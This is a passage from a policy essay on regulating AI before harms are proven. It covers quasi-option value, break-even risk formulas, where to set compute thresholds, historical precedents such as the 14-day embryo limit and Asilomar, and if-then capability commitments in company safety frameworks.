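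Collingridge doubted that better prediction would solve the problem, and advised keeping technologies easy to change. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser (2026), in *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, want regulators to be flexible too, by observing, learning and adjusting. Amodei describes the transparency laws that Anthropic supported in 2025 as a way to preserve options and prepare for a faster response later. He heads a company that such laws regulate, so he has an interest in how they turn out. His reasoning is still sound if the early laws produce information that officials later use.

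Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered a stretch of wilderness that could be developed but never restored. If people may later learn that the wilderness is worth more than they thought, leaving it alone has an extra value, because they can still develop it next year. Economists call this quasi-option value. Sunstein (2006) applies the idea to regulation in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, arguing that when regulators know little about an irreversible harm, they should be willing to pay for the option of preventing it later.

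Some decisions about AI are clearly irreversible. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't recall the copies, so a short delay for testing before publication preserves the option of withholding them.

But irreversibility can also be a reason to wait. The OECD notes that the costs of a policy may be irreversible too, as when firms buy equipment with only one use. In *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, Robert Pindyck (2001) shows how the two kinds of irreversibility work against each other. In his example, a policy that costs $2 billion would stop a source of pollution, and the pollution already present clears at 2 percent a year. Each ton now does $20 of damage a year. In ten years people will learn whether that damage has fallen to $10 or risen to $30, with each outcome equally likely.

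An ordinary comparison of costs and benefits favors acting at once, since the policy would cost $2 billion and prevent $2.5 billion of damage. Waiting ten years, and then adopting the policy only if the damage proves high, is better by $87 million because there is an even chance that society will never need to spend the $2 billion. If the pollution clears at only 1 percent a year, the damage lasts longer, and acting at once is better by $162 million.

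Greater uncertainty doesn't necessarily strengthen the case for acting early. When Pindyck changes the two possible damage figures to $0 and $40, the worst case gets worse, yet the advantage of waiting rises to $506 million. In the worst case, society adopts the policy after ten years anyway, so the advantage of waiting depends on the money it saves in the good case.

Whether this carries over to AI depends on how the harm would arrive. In Pindyck's example, pollution builds up gradually, and the policy still works after a ten-year wait. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI failures to build up gradually too, with small ones giving warning of larger ones. If a catastrophe could happen during the wait, the worst case counts fully and the result may be reversed. People who disagree about waiting often disagree more about how the harm would arrive than about how uncertain the future is.

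How easily a rule can be reversed also matters. On Pindyck's figures, acting at once would beat waiting, even with the faster clearing, if repeal after ten years could recover more than about three-quarters of the $2 billion. A yearly reporting duty is fairly close to this, because most of its cost stops when the legislature repeals it. A licensing system is harder to undo. Companies that it kept from starting will not appear as soon as it is repealed, and the licensing agency, the auditors and any large developers it shields from competition will have reasons to keep it. Even a numerical threshold can become hard to change, as California's $500 million revenue threshold did after New York copied it. An expiry date would help, though legislators can renew a law out of habit.

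### How likely the catastrophe has to be

A simple calculation shows what a supporter of an early rule has to believe. Let C be the cost of the rule, L the loss from a catastrophe, p the probability of the catastrophe without the rule, and e the share of the risk that the rule removes. The expected loss without the rule is pL, and the rule prevents epL of it. The rule breaks even when that equals its cost:

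p = C / (eL)

Suppose a rule costs $1 billion and removes 10 percent of the risk of a catastrophe that would cost $1 trillion. The break-even probability, p, is then 1 percent, so the rule is worth having if the chance of the catastrophe is higher than that over the period in which people pay for the rule. The table varies these figures, all of which are invented.

| Case | Cost (C) | Share of risk removed (e) | Loss (L) | Break-even probability (p) |
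|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | $1 billion | 10% | $1 trillion | 1% |
| Light reporting rule | $10 million | 1% | $1 trillion | 0.1% |
| Demanding license | $20 billion | 20% | $1 trillion | 10% |
| Starting example, but most dangerous models fall below the line | $1 billion | 1% | $1 trillion | 10% |
| Starting example with a far larger loss | $1 billion | 10% | $100 trillion | 0.01% |

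The reporting rule removes very little risk, but a small probability is enough to justify it, while justifying the license takes a probability a hundred times as high. A critic can therefore accept the reporting rule and reject the license without changing any belief about AI.

The fourth row shows what happens to a fixed compute threshold as training methods improve. The rule can remove no more of the risk than the models it covers create, so e falls as those models account for a smaller share. The cost may stay the same, but with a lower e, the rule is justified only if a catastrophe is more likely.

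The formula can account for Sunstein's objection if C includes the harm the rule does, such as delaying a medicine. It leaves out the dislike of large losses that leads people to buy insurance. Sunstein observes that most people would rather lose $20 for certain than take a 1 percent chance of losing $1,980, although the gamble's average loss is slightly smaller, at $19.80. A government that shared this preference would accept the rule at a somewhat lower probability.

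### Whether anyone knows the probability

The formula is of little use if nobody can say whether p is above or below 1 percent. In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology) that forecasts of human extinction from AI have this problem. They wrote that a forecaster can justify a probability to a skeptic in three ways.

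One way to estimate the risk of extinction by AI is to count similar past events, as car insurers do. There are none, and Narayanan and Kapoor think comparisons with extinct animals or the industrial revolution can't show whether people could lose control of a superintelligent system. Another way is to calculate the risk from a theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand the physics well enough to extrapolate to large ones, but AI risk depends on technical progress and politics. The only other method is personal judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers."

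They illustrate the problem with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022. Participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, and the middle half of the experts ranged from 0.25 to 12 percent. The median among superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events, was 0.38 percent. These forecasts are four years old and predate both GPT-4 and the attacks by AI agents in 2026, so they are poor evidence of what experts believe today.

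A forecaster's good record on other questions isn't strong evidence that their estimates of AI risk are accurate, either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who is just as good but never gives a figure below 1 percent. The second could overestimate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. Yet with the logarithmic score, a common way of grading forecasts, it would take about a hundred million predictions to show reliably that the first was better. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that estimates of AI risk are too high, because people who worry about AI are more likely to work on it and to take up forecasting.

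Under the formula, such errors have serious consequences when L is very large. If the loss is $100 trillion, a rule costing $1 billion breaks even at a probability of 0.01 percent, far below either median in the tournament. If L includes everyone who might ever be born, almost any probability will justify almost any rule. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal reward makes it rational to believe in God.

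Hickman (2024), who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus, replied in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that probabilities for rare and unprecedented events are useful in general and can be useful for policy. A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil, pointed out that the uncertainty applies in both directions. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, which is also a confident forecast about the same unprecedented event. The reader also asked why policies should have to be helpful if the risk is negligible, but not if it is high.

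This seems right as a point about knowledge. A legislature that rejects the rule in the starting example is acting as if the probability were below 1 percent, even if no one states a number. Narayanan and Kapoor respond on political grounds that people who want to restrict others' freedom must justify their probability estimates, while those who oppose the restriction need not. A person can accept that burden for a ban and still think it excessive for a rule that requires a few large companies to fill in a form.

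Ignoring forecasts and using only data would not help either. The blogger titotal observes in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that a trend line fitted to deaths from AI so far would probably give a very low chance of extinction. But the trend line would describe current systems, and the worry is about future ones.

Another reader of the 2024 essay objected that the formula requires the probability of a catastrophe without the rule, which is unclear for AI. For an asteroid, it is the chance of impact if nobody tries to deflect it. But AI companies work on controlling their systems partly because customers want products that follow instructions. Forecasters who assume different amounts of this safety work may give different probabilities even if they agree about everything else.

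*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) takes a middle position. A risk threshold states how much risk is too much, for instance by limiting how far a model may raise the chance that criminals cause a certain amount of damage. Koessler and colleagues think this is the most principled kind of line, but agree that estimates of AI risk are highly unreliable. They would therefore have companies and regulators use the estimates, along with other considerations, to help set capability thresholds, but not base release decisions on the estimates alone. They also warn that a strict limit would tempt companies to produce low estimates.

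Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to forecasts of milestones, such as AI's performance on particular tasks or its economic effects, because forecasters can build a track record on them. They want governments to choose policies that do some good across the whole range of risk estimates. The reporting rule in the table comes close, because it is justified at a probability of 0.1 percent and the information might be useful even if the true probability were zero.

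### Where to put the line

The break-even formula takes the line as given. A second example, also with invented numbers, shows how far beliefs about danger can move it.

Suppose models become dangerous at some unknown amount of training computation between 10^25 and 10^28 operations, and every power of ten in that range is equally likely to contain the point. Lawmakers put the line at 10^(25+x), where x runs from 0 to 3. A low line covers many harmless models. Suppose this needless coverage costs 100 units at 10^25 and a tenth as much with each power of ten above it, which makes 100 × 10^(-x). A high line risks missing danger that begins below it. The chance of that is x/3, and the loss if it happens is L, so the expected loss is Lx/3. The total expected cost is:

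100 × 10^(-x) + Lx/3

| x | Line, in operations | Total cost if L = 60 | Total cost if L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.9 | 7.9 × 10^25 | 30.6 | 13.5 |
| 1.06 | 1.15 × 10^26 | 29.9 | 9.8 |
| 1.2 | 1.6 × 10^26 | 30.3 | 7.5 |
| 2.36 | 2.3 × 10^27 | 47.6 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 10^28 | 60.1 | 3.1 |

With L at 60, the best value of x is about 1.06. Moving to 0.9 or 1.2 raises the cost by only about 2 percent at most, although the second of those lines is twice as high as the first. Lawmakers who chose anything in this region would do almost equally well, so they could pick the roundest number and lose practically nothing. The ends of the range are much worse, at 100 and about 60. (The best line falls near California's only because of the numbers chosen for the example.)

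With L at 3, the best x is about 2.36. In general, the best line is about 691/L times 10^25 operations, as long as that falls within the range. Someone who thinks missed danger would be a twentieth as harmful should therefore want a line twenty times as high. Choosing the line that suits an L of 60 when the true figure is 3 makes the loss about three and a half times the minimum, while choosing the line that suits 3 when the true figure is 60 makes it about 60 percent higher than the minimum.

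L is the expected harm once dangerous models escape the rule, so it depends on both how bad a disaster would be and how likely it is. The dispute over probabilities therefore affects L too, and two lawmakers who agree on every fact about training costs could still want lines that differ by more than a factor of ten.

Some of the other assumptions matter just as much. If the range of possible danger points ran from 10^27 to 10^30, the best line with L at 60 would be 10^27, because a lower one would cover more harmless models and no additional dangerous ones. The answer also depends on coverage costs falling steeply as the line rises, which is plausible for mid-2025, when far fewer models were above 10^26 operations than above 10^25. If the cost only halved with each power of ten, the best line for an L of 60 would rise to about 6 × 10^26.

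The example assumes that missing a dangerous model does the same harm wherever danger begins. But if danger began far below the line, a larger number of dangerous models would escape the rule, which is a reason for a lower line. The example also assumes that safeguards work perfectly above the line. If they prevented only half the loss, covering a dangerous model would save only half of L, and the best line would be twice as high.

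The most doubtful assumption is that a single number of operations marks where danger begins. As training methods improve, the whole range moves down. The slowest rate of improvement considered for compute thresholds is a halving every 16 months. At that rate, the best line would fall by a factor of about 1.7 in a year if coverage costs moved down with it. Leaving the line unchanged for a year would add only about 3 percent to the cost when L is 60. After four years, the line would be eight times too high and the cost roughly 35 percent above the minimum.

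## Lines drawn in advance in other fields

Invented numbers can show how a line becomes misplaced over time, but not how people treat it once they can cross it. Most AI thresholds are too new to provide that evidence. Scientists and governments drew lines much earlier for embryo research, genetic engineering, laser weapons and modified crops, in each case before anyone had demonstrated serious harm.

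### Fourteen days for an embryo

After Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilization (IVF), was born in 1978, the British government asked the philosopher Mary Warnock to chair an inquiry into the new techniques. The Committee of Inquiry into Human Fertilisation and Embryology (1984) recommended making it a crime to keep a human embryo alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days after fertilization. Parliament enacted this limit in 1990. It did not restrict anyone's work at the time. Warnock (2017) recalled that laboratories had mostly kept embryos for three to five days, and that no one had gone beyond nine days before 2016.

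The committee accepted the premise of the sharp-point complaint. Its report described development as a continuous process with "no one single identifiable stage" at which keeping an embryo alive becomes wrong. The members still wanted a precise limit, to calm public anxiety. The people and organizations that gave evidence suggested several:

- about day 6, when an embryo begins to implant in the womb
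- days 11 to 13, when implantation ends (the Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Physicians)
- day 14 (the British Medical Association)
- day 17, when early neural development begins (the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists)
- day 22 or 23, when the neural tube, which becomes the brain and spinal cord, begins to close

The committee chose 14 days because the primitive streak appears at about day 15. The streak, a heaping-up of cells, is the first recognizable feature of the embryo itself rather than of the tissue that becomes the placenta. It also marks the last point at which an embryo can split into identical twins, so before then nobody can tell whether there will be one individual, two or none.

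Warnock later called the charge of arbitrariness "partly justified". She wrote that the committee had not picked the number at random, but could have chosen a slightly different one. That makes 14 an arbitrary point within a range. It is harder to say whether the range was justified, because it rested on a moral compromise. People who think an embryo has a right to life from fertilization reject every limit in the range, and three of the committee's 16 members opposed all research on embryos. People who care only about pain could accept a limit well after day 23.

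A stage of development would have matched the committee's reasoning better than a number of days. Warnock preferred the number because, under a stage-based rule, a scientist accused of breaking the law could argue that the embryo was developing slowly, and experts would have to investigate each case. But "everyone can count up to 14". Legislators have a similar reason for counting the operations used to train an AI model instead of judging its ability. The 1990 act uses both a stage and a number of days. According to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British body, the act forbids keeping an embryo after the primitive streak appears, and treats the streak as having appeared by the end of day 14 at the latest.

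*Developmental Landmarks and the Warnock Report* (Franklin, 2019) quotes a 1983 briefing paper from the committee's files. The briefing paper called proposed cut-off points based on how long laboratories could keep an embryo alive "somewhat arbitrary", since a breakthrough in technology could overturn the reasons for them. Jenny Croft, the committee's secretary, said in an interview that such a limit would have become indefensible as soon as "some clever person" kept an embryo going for 21 days. The members therefore looked for a reason that would still hold as techniques improved. The American AI threshold of 10^26 operations is more exposed to this problem, because the best explanation for it is that no model of 2023 had reached it.

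Politics also influenced the decision. By November 1983 the committee and the government had received 284 letters objecting to experiments on embryos and eight supporting IVF. Warnock had privately told officials that she saw no objection to experiments at any stage, but public feeling seemed strong enough to require a cut-off. The Hastings Center's *Call to Revisit a Line in the Sand Limiting Human Embryo Research* describes the rule as a way to allow research despite people's very different moral views, and says nobody meant it to mark the start of moral status.

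### After laboratories reached the limit

In 2016 two teams, one in Britain and one in the United States, grew human embryos for almost two weeks. Both stopped by day 14 or when the primitive streak formed. The law required the British team to stop, while the American team was following an international norm, according to *Rethinking Human Embryo Research Policies*. The paper also says the limit was not chosen arbitrarily.

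In 2021, the International Society for Stem Cell Research took growing human embryos beyond 14 days off its guidelines' list of prohibited activities, according to *Human embryo research, stem cell-derived embryo models and in vitro gametogenesis* (Clark, Brivanlou and colleagues, 2021). The change allowed a specialized committee to consider such a project if local law permitted it and the public broadly supported it. Clark and colleagues, who worked on the revision, call the old rule "somewhat arbitrary" but say it marked off a clear period, before the body axis and nervous system begin to form. Some of the group wanted to keep the limit because scientists had only just gained access to the second week of development and still had plenty to learn from it.

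In 2024 Britain's fertility regulator recommended letting researchers apply, case by case, to keep embryos for up to 28 days (BioNews, *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*, 2024). On December 8, 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics (2026) recommended a maximum of 30 days. The regulator would also enforce a shorter limit specific to each project. Parliament has not changed the law.

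Unlike Warnock's reasons, the reasons for the new numbers concern what researchers would gain. Scientists know little about days 14 to 28, but after day 28 they can study tissue that women donate after a miscarriage or termination. A limit of 30 days instead of 28 would give them a better chance of seeing the neural tube finish closing. The Nuffield working group also considered 56 days, which had less public support, according to 许 (2026), in *伦理机构建议英国放宽人类胚胎体外培养限制至30天*, a Chinese summary of a report in the journal Science. These are respectable reasons for choosing 28 or 30 over 20 or 56, but someone who objects to using embryos at all will not find them relevant. In the same article, Ben Hurlbut, a bioethicist at Arizona State University, replies that useful discoveries do not justify removing an ethical limit. For example, scientists may not destroy groups of neurons in a living person's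 brain, even if the person consents and medicine would benefit.

Anna Smajdor, an ethicist at the University of Oslo, doubts that the 14-day rule was ever much of a constraint. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body*, Smajdor points out that scientists accepted the rule when they could not keep embryos that long, and started asking for an extension when they could. This is a fair point about the first 26 years after the act, when the rule's survival was little evidence of whether 14 days was a good limit. Since 2016, though, the law has held for ten years against people who could break it and had reasons to want to.

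AI lawmakers had much less time, since Grok 3 passed 10^26 operations about 16 months after Biden's order set that line. The larger difference is that better training methods raise the ability that 10^26 operations can produce. In embryo research, better techniques changed who could reach the 14-day line, but a 14-day embryo has the same features today as in 1984.

Embryo research has a close parallel to distillation, which lets small AI models acquire abilities without crossing a compute threshold. Scientists can now use stem cells to make structures that resemble parts of an embryo. *Addressing the ethical issues raised by synthetic human entities with embryo-like features* notes that some of these structures develop a primitive streak without breaking the 14-day rule, because they are not intact embryos. Counting days since fertilization also makes little sense for them, since they form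 without it. The society's 2021 guidelines exempted these structures from the 14-day rule and required more review for those that imitate a whole embryo.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species. Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, had planned to put DNA from a monkey tumor virus into a kind of bacteria that lives in the human gut, and colleagues worried about what would happen if the bacteria escaped. Although no one had fallen ill, Berg and other scientists published a letter in July 1974 asking laboratories to stop such work until they could assess the hazards. Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, in California, to decide how to resume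 the work.

Scientists at the Asilomar Conference on recombinant DNA matched precautions to their best guess about the danger. *Asilomar Conference*, an encyclopedia entry, says that they called for an end to experiments with known carcinogens, toxin genes and genes for antibiotic resistance, and left scientists to prove that other work was safe. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these ideas into guidelines in 1976, with four levels of laboratory containment. The guidelines also banned cultures of more than 10 liters if the recombinant DNA in them was known to make harmful products. That limit roughly separates laboratory work from industrial production, although a spill of 11 liters is hardly worse than a spill of nine.

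Critics mainly complained that there was no evidence. The French biologist Philippe Kourilsky, who attended the meeting, later asked how anyone could have found out the real danger without taking some risk by experimenting. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to think the alarm was a mistake.

Experiments soon supported the critics. NIH scientists put the DNA of a mouse virus into laboratory bacteria, exposed mice to them, and found that the bacteria were far less infectious than the virus itself. The agency relaxed its guidelines at the end of 1978 and again, rapidly, in the early 1980s. Donald Fredrickson, its director at the time of the first revision, describes a "long struggle" to revise them in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*. One reason for the struggle was that the 1976 guidelines included no proper procedure for changing them, so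 a proposal to revise them could look like an attempt to break them. The caution probably set research back by two or three years at most.

Asilomar is a good precedent for acting on weak evidence, provided the rules change when better evidence arrives. The original FRONTIER bill, under which an official could raise AI thresholds but not lower them, would have suited Asilomar well, because the danger turned out to be smaller than people feared. With AI, the evidence on cyberattacks since 2023 has pointed to greater danger. Biologists could test their central worry on mice in a sealed laboratory, but no comparable experiment would show whether people could lose control of a much more capable model. The NIH could enforce its guidelines by withdrawing money because it paid for much of the research, whereas AI companies raise their own funding.

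### Blinding lasers

By the late 1980s several armies were developing lasers that could damage eyes at long range. Doctors already knew from laboratory and industrial accidents that a strong enough beam burns the retina before the victim can blink, and that no treatment restores it. Sweden and the International Committee of the Red Cross, among others, pressed for a ban, and in October 1995 governments meeting in Vienna adopted a protocol against such weapons. A Chinese company had begun offering one for sale that year, but the weapons were not yet widely used.

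The Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons prohibits using or transferring lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. It counts a loss of vision as serious if acuity falls below 20/200 in both eyes, a common legal definition of blindness. A soldier whose sight fell to 20/190 would be hardly better off than one whose sight fell to 20/210, yet the threshold caused little controversy. The drafters adopted a threshold that doctors and benefit offices already used, which is a reasonable way to choose a point within a range.

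The more serious complaint was that forbidding soldiers to blind an enemy they could lawfully kill seemed odd. Supporters answered that the laws of war have long prohibited suffering beyond what is needed to put a soldier out of action, and that blindness lasts long after a war. No public record shows any army using blinding lasers on a large scale since then. Armies do use "dazzlers", which impair sight temporarily, and lasers that find targets or disable sensors. The protocol allows all of these, even if they accidentally blind a soldier. States therefore gave up very little, so their compliance is less impressive than it first appears.

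This approach is hard to apply to AI because it depends on what a weapon is designed to do. The same model may both find flaws in software and repair them, and its developer may have designed it only to write code.

### Genetically modified crops in Europe

Since 1990 European law has required a risk assessment and official approval before anyone releases a genetically modified organism into the environment. Officials had no evidence of harm to people, but they worried about allergies, damage to wildlife, and genes spreading to wild plants. Between 1998 and 2004 several governments blocked all new approvals. European farmers now grow only one modified crop commercially, an insect-resistant maize, mostly in Spain.

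Two of the complaints about AI thresholds also apply to European Union law on genetically modified crops. Food made from these crops needs a label unless the modified material is an accidental or technically unavoidable trace of no more than 0.9 percent of an ingredient. That number was clearly a compromise, since the European Commission had proposed 1 percent and the European Parliament had wanted 0.5 percent. The stronger complaint is that the law uses the wrong measure, because it covers plants based on how breeders altered them. In 2018 the European Court of Justice ruled that the law applied to crops made by newer gene editing, while crops bred by treating seeds with radiation or chemicals stayed exempt because of their long safety record. Two plants with the same mutation could therefore face different rules.

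The evidence on health favors the critics. A 2010 European Commission review covered more than 130 research projects and concluded that genetically modified organisms were no riskier in themselves than conventionally bred plants. The rules also meant forgoing benefits. Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim pooled 147 studies in 2014 and found that, on average, modified crops had raised yields by 22 percent and farmers' profits by 68 percent, and had cut chemical pesticide use by 37 percent.

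European farmers would probably have gained less than that, because the gains were larger in developing countries. In 2016 the US National Academies found little sign in national data that modified crops had made American yields grow faster. Some of the environmental concerns also had a basis. In British field trials published in 2003, modified beet and oilseed rape left fewer weeds and insects for wildlife than conventional crops did, though modified maize left more. The weedkillers used with the crops caused these differences, so a rule on weedkillers would have addressed the problem more directly. On health alone, the precaution seems to have done more harm than good. The overall balance is less certain, partly because many European shoppers distrusted the crops and might have refused them anyway.

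The EU has been slow to revise its disputed line. In 2023 the European Commission proposed treating plants with no more than 20 limited genetic changes much like conventional ones, and negotiators reached a provisional deal on a new law in December 2025. The French food safety agency objected that the proposed criteria lacked a scientific basis.

Compute thresholds, like the crop rules, depend on how something was made. This approach was harder to justify for crops, because regulators could examine a finished plant in a greenhouse before anyone grew it in a field. An AI developer that wants to know its duties before training has no finished model to test.

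### Why some lines lasted

| Line | Marker | Scope | Who wanted to cross | Way to revise | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day embryo limit | Days since fertilization | One kind of experiment | Almost nobody until 2016, some researchers since | Act of Parliament | Still British law; dropped from international guidelines in 2021 |
| Recombinant DNA guidelines | Type of gene and containment level | Much of a new science | Many biologists at once | Poor at first, then regular revision by the NIH | Relaxed from 1978 |
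| Blinding laser protocol | Purpose of the design | One effect of one weapon | Few armies | Agreement among member states | Still in force |
| European crop rules | Breeding method | A whole industry | Seed companies and some farmers | Agreement among EU institutions | Resented and only now changing |

Narrow scope and a lack of people eager to cross the line fit the results better than a visible marker or ease of revision. These two factors are hard to separate with only four cases, because a narrow rule usually gets in fewer people's way. A visible marker helped the embryo limit, but the laser ban has had far less trouble than the crop rules, even though a laser's purpose is harder to check than a breeding method. The two most durable lines were hard to change, though revision prevented decades of damage from a mistaken rule on recombinant DNA.

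This evidence suggests that AI thresholds will come under heavy pressure. A count of operations is a fairly clear marker, but companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars partly to train models far above 10^26 operations. In this respect AI is closer to recombinant DNA and modified crops than to blinding lasers, which makes a good procedure for revising the thresholds more important. The pressure should be weaker under California's SB 53 than under a licensing law, because a developer that crosses the California threshold has to publish documents and report incidents, while a scientist who keeps an embryo for 15 days commits a crime.

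These cases are not a random sample. People remember Asilomar because scientists restrained themselves, the embryo limit because it lasted, and the crop rules because they caused a trade dispute. They may never notice an early rule that prevented a disaster, and they tend to forget the ones that failed. In 1899, for example, governments at The Hague agreed to a five-year ban on dropping explosives from balloons, four years before the Wright brothers first flew. The ban had a visible marker, a narrow scope and an expiry date that forced a review. By the time it came up for renewal in 1907, flight had begun to look useful in war, and France and Germany were among the powers that declined to sign. Both countries bombed cities from the air in the First World War.

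## Rules that take effect when a capability appears

The delegates who banned bombing from balloons in 1899 had to guess what aircraft would one day be able to do. A rule requires less guesswork if its main duties start only when the feared capability exists. People in AI policy call such a rule an if-then commitment. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) describes the general form, in which a developer whose model has capability X must have safeguards Y in place, and must delay releasing or even developing the model if they are not ready. A company can promise this voluntarily, or a government can require it. Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, discloses that he is married to the president of Anthropic and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

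### Agreeing on a rule without agreeing on a forecast

If-then commitments are one answer to the charge that early AI rules are speculative. A ban on very large models assumes that they will be dangerous, whereas an if-then rule assumes only that a model able to guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction would need safeguards. Someone who expects no such model for fifty years can agree with that. Karnofsky thinks people who expect the capability soon would value the safeguards, while people who doubt it will ever arrive would see the rule as little more than a duty to run tests. Transformer pointed out that supporters of evidence-based AI policy, who are often wary of early rules, had proposed a very similar plan that matches possible capabilities and harms to responses.

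The argument works only if the tests are cheap and fairly accurate. Suppose testing and preparation cost a company $5 million a year, and the safeguards would cost another $100 million. A skeptic who thinks there is a 2 percent chance that the capability is present expects the rule to cost $7 million. Someone who puts the chance at 80 percent expects it to cost $85 million and thinks the money well spent. But if the tests fail to clear a harmless model 30 percent of the time, and the company must then apply the safeguards, the skeptic's expected cost rises to about $36 million, most of it for safeguards on models that don't need them.

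Preparing for these rules also depends on forecasts, because safeguards take a long time to build. Anthropic said that several of its teams had to hire much faster to have a reasonable chance of finishing their safeguards before a model required them. A company that doubts the capability will ever arrive has little reason to prepare, but if it is wrong, it may have to hold back a finished model.

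People who agree on when a capability will appear can still disagree about what should happen once it does. Karnofsky concedes that a capability's danger depends on society's defenses. Strict controls on DNA synthesis, he says, might stop even an attacker who had excellent advice. An if-then commitment removes the need to predict when a capability will appear, but someone still has to judge beforehand how much harm it would do.

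### One threshold in five documents

Anthropic published the first company framework of this kind in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund from the Centre for the Governance of AI, reports that 11 other companies had followed by early 2026. The frameworks also influenced the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025 as a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act. The code calls for companies to define risk levels in terms of capabilities, including at least one level that the model has not yet reached.

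All of them cover help with biological weapons. The table compares how they word that threshold, starting with Karnofsky's illustrative example. The Anthropic row is based on the July version of the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

| Document | What the model could do | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's example, 2024 | Give a malicious non-expert a substantial chance, such as more than 10 percent, of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon | No release until determined users reliably fail to get the help, and no storage until terrorists are very unlikely to steal the weights |
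| Anthropic, July 2026 | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use a potentially catastrophic weapon | Filters on requests and answers, access controls, searches for ways around them, and security for the weights |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Give novices meaningful help in making known biological or chemical threats | Sufficient safeguards before release |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Significantly help someone with few resources to cause mass casualties | Stronger security, and a safety argument that company officials must approve before general release |
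| EU code of practice, July 2025 | Whatever the company's own levels specify | The company may proceed only if it finds the risk acceptable by criteria it has set and justified |

Karnofsky's version is the most exact. The attacker it describes would probably have a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. The company versions depend on words such as "significantly" and "meaningful", so two competent examiners could agree on everything a model did and still disagree about whether it had reached the threshold. This problem is a milder form of the complaint that nobody can define superintelligence.

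Anthropic's separate threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons is worded more exactly. It applies if a model could replace one of the leading specialists, perhaps a few hundred people, whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. The harm must be at least comparable to that of COVID-19. Anthropic must compare the model with a world that has only the AI models of 2023, so it can't make each new model look harmless by comparing it with the one before. However, Anthropic did not define "significantly help" in its threshold for known weapons.

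### Why a test can fail to settle the matter

The most direct test would be to give ordinary people a model, some equipment and several months, ask them to make and release a weapon, and compare them with a group that had no model. Nobody can run that experiment safely, so Karnofsky describes three substitutes. Researchers can set laboratory tasks that resemble the hardest steps but use a harmless organism. They can have a human expert play the part of a future model to learn which steps people most need help with. Or they can ask the model questions about biology, which is much cheaper and was the usual method in 2024.

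A biology quiz is far easier than advising someone through months of laboratory work. A model that fails the quiz probably can't give useful advice, but one that passes may or may not be dangerous. Quizzes therefore worked well for ruling out danger while models were bad at biology, and became much less useful once models were good at it.

In October 2024 Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance and began to require a positive argument that each model was far enough below its thresholds. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect on May 14, 2025 let the company release a model if it was far enough below the threshold, or if it was above the threshold and the stronger ASL-3 safeguards were in place. In practice, the safeguards had come to apply when Anthropic could not rule the capability out. Later in May it could not show that Claude Opus 4 was far enough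 below the threshold, so it activated ASL-3 without having established that the model was above it.

That was a reasonable way to handle the doubt, because the safeguards turned out to be affordable. Anthropic (2026) reported in February that it had put them in place alone and at reasonable cost. They included increasingly accurate filters that block dangerous requests and answers. But it also described a "zone of ambiguity" in which its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could not make a strong case that the risk was either low or high. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models become available before studies of this kind finish.

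Anthropic had also hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but it now says this mostly did not happen. If the company is unsure whether a model has reached the threshold, a skeptic has no reason to treat the announcement as evidence of danger. The precaution may well have protected the public from Anthropic's own model, but it gave skeptics and worried forecasters no fact they could agree on.

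### Working back from an acceptable risk

The word "significantly" leaves open how much help is too much. Koessler and colleagues would settle this with a risk threshold, a limit on acceptable risk. Regulators or companies would first set the limit, then map the ways a capability could lead to harm, and put the capability threshold where the estimated risk reaches the limit.

An example with invented numbers shows how this might work. Let R be the most that a model may add to the yearly probability of a biological attack killing more than 1,000 people. Let N be the number of serious attempts each year by people using the model, c the share of successful attempts that would kill that many, and b the share of attempts in which safeguards prevent the model from helping. As long as the probabilities are small, the model may raise an attacker's chance of success by about:

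R / (N × c × (1 − b))

| Accepted added risk per year (R) | Attempts per year (N) | Share that kill over 1,000 (c) | Share blocked (b) | Permitted rise in chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5 | 1 in 50 | 0 | 1 percentage point |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50 | 1 in 50 | 0 | 0.1 points |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5 | 1 in 50 | 95% | 20 points |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 5 | 1 in 50 | 0 | 0.001 points |

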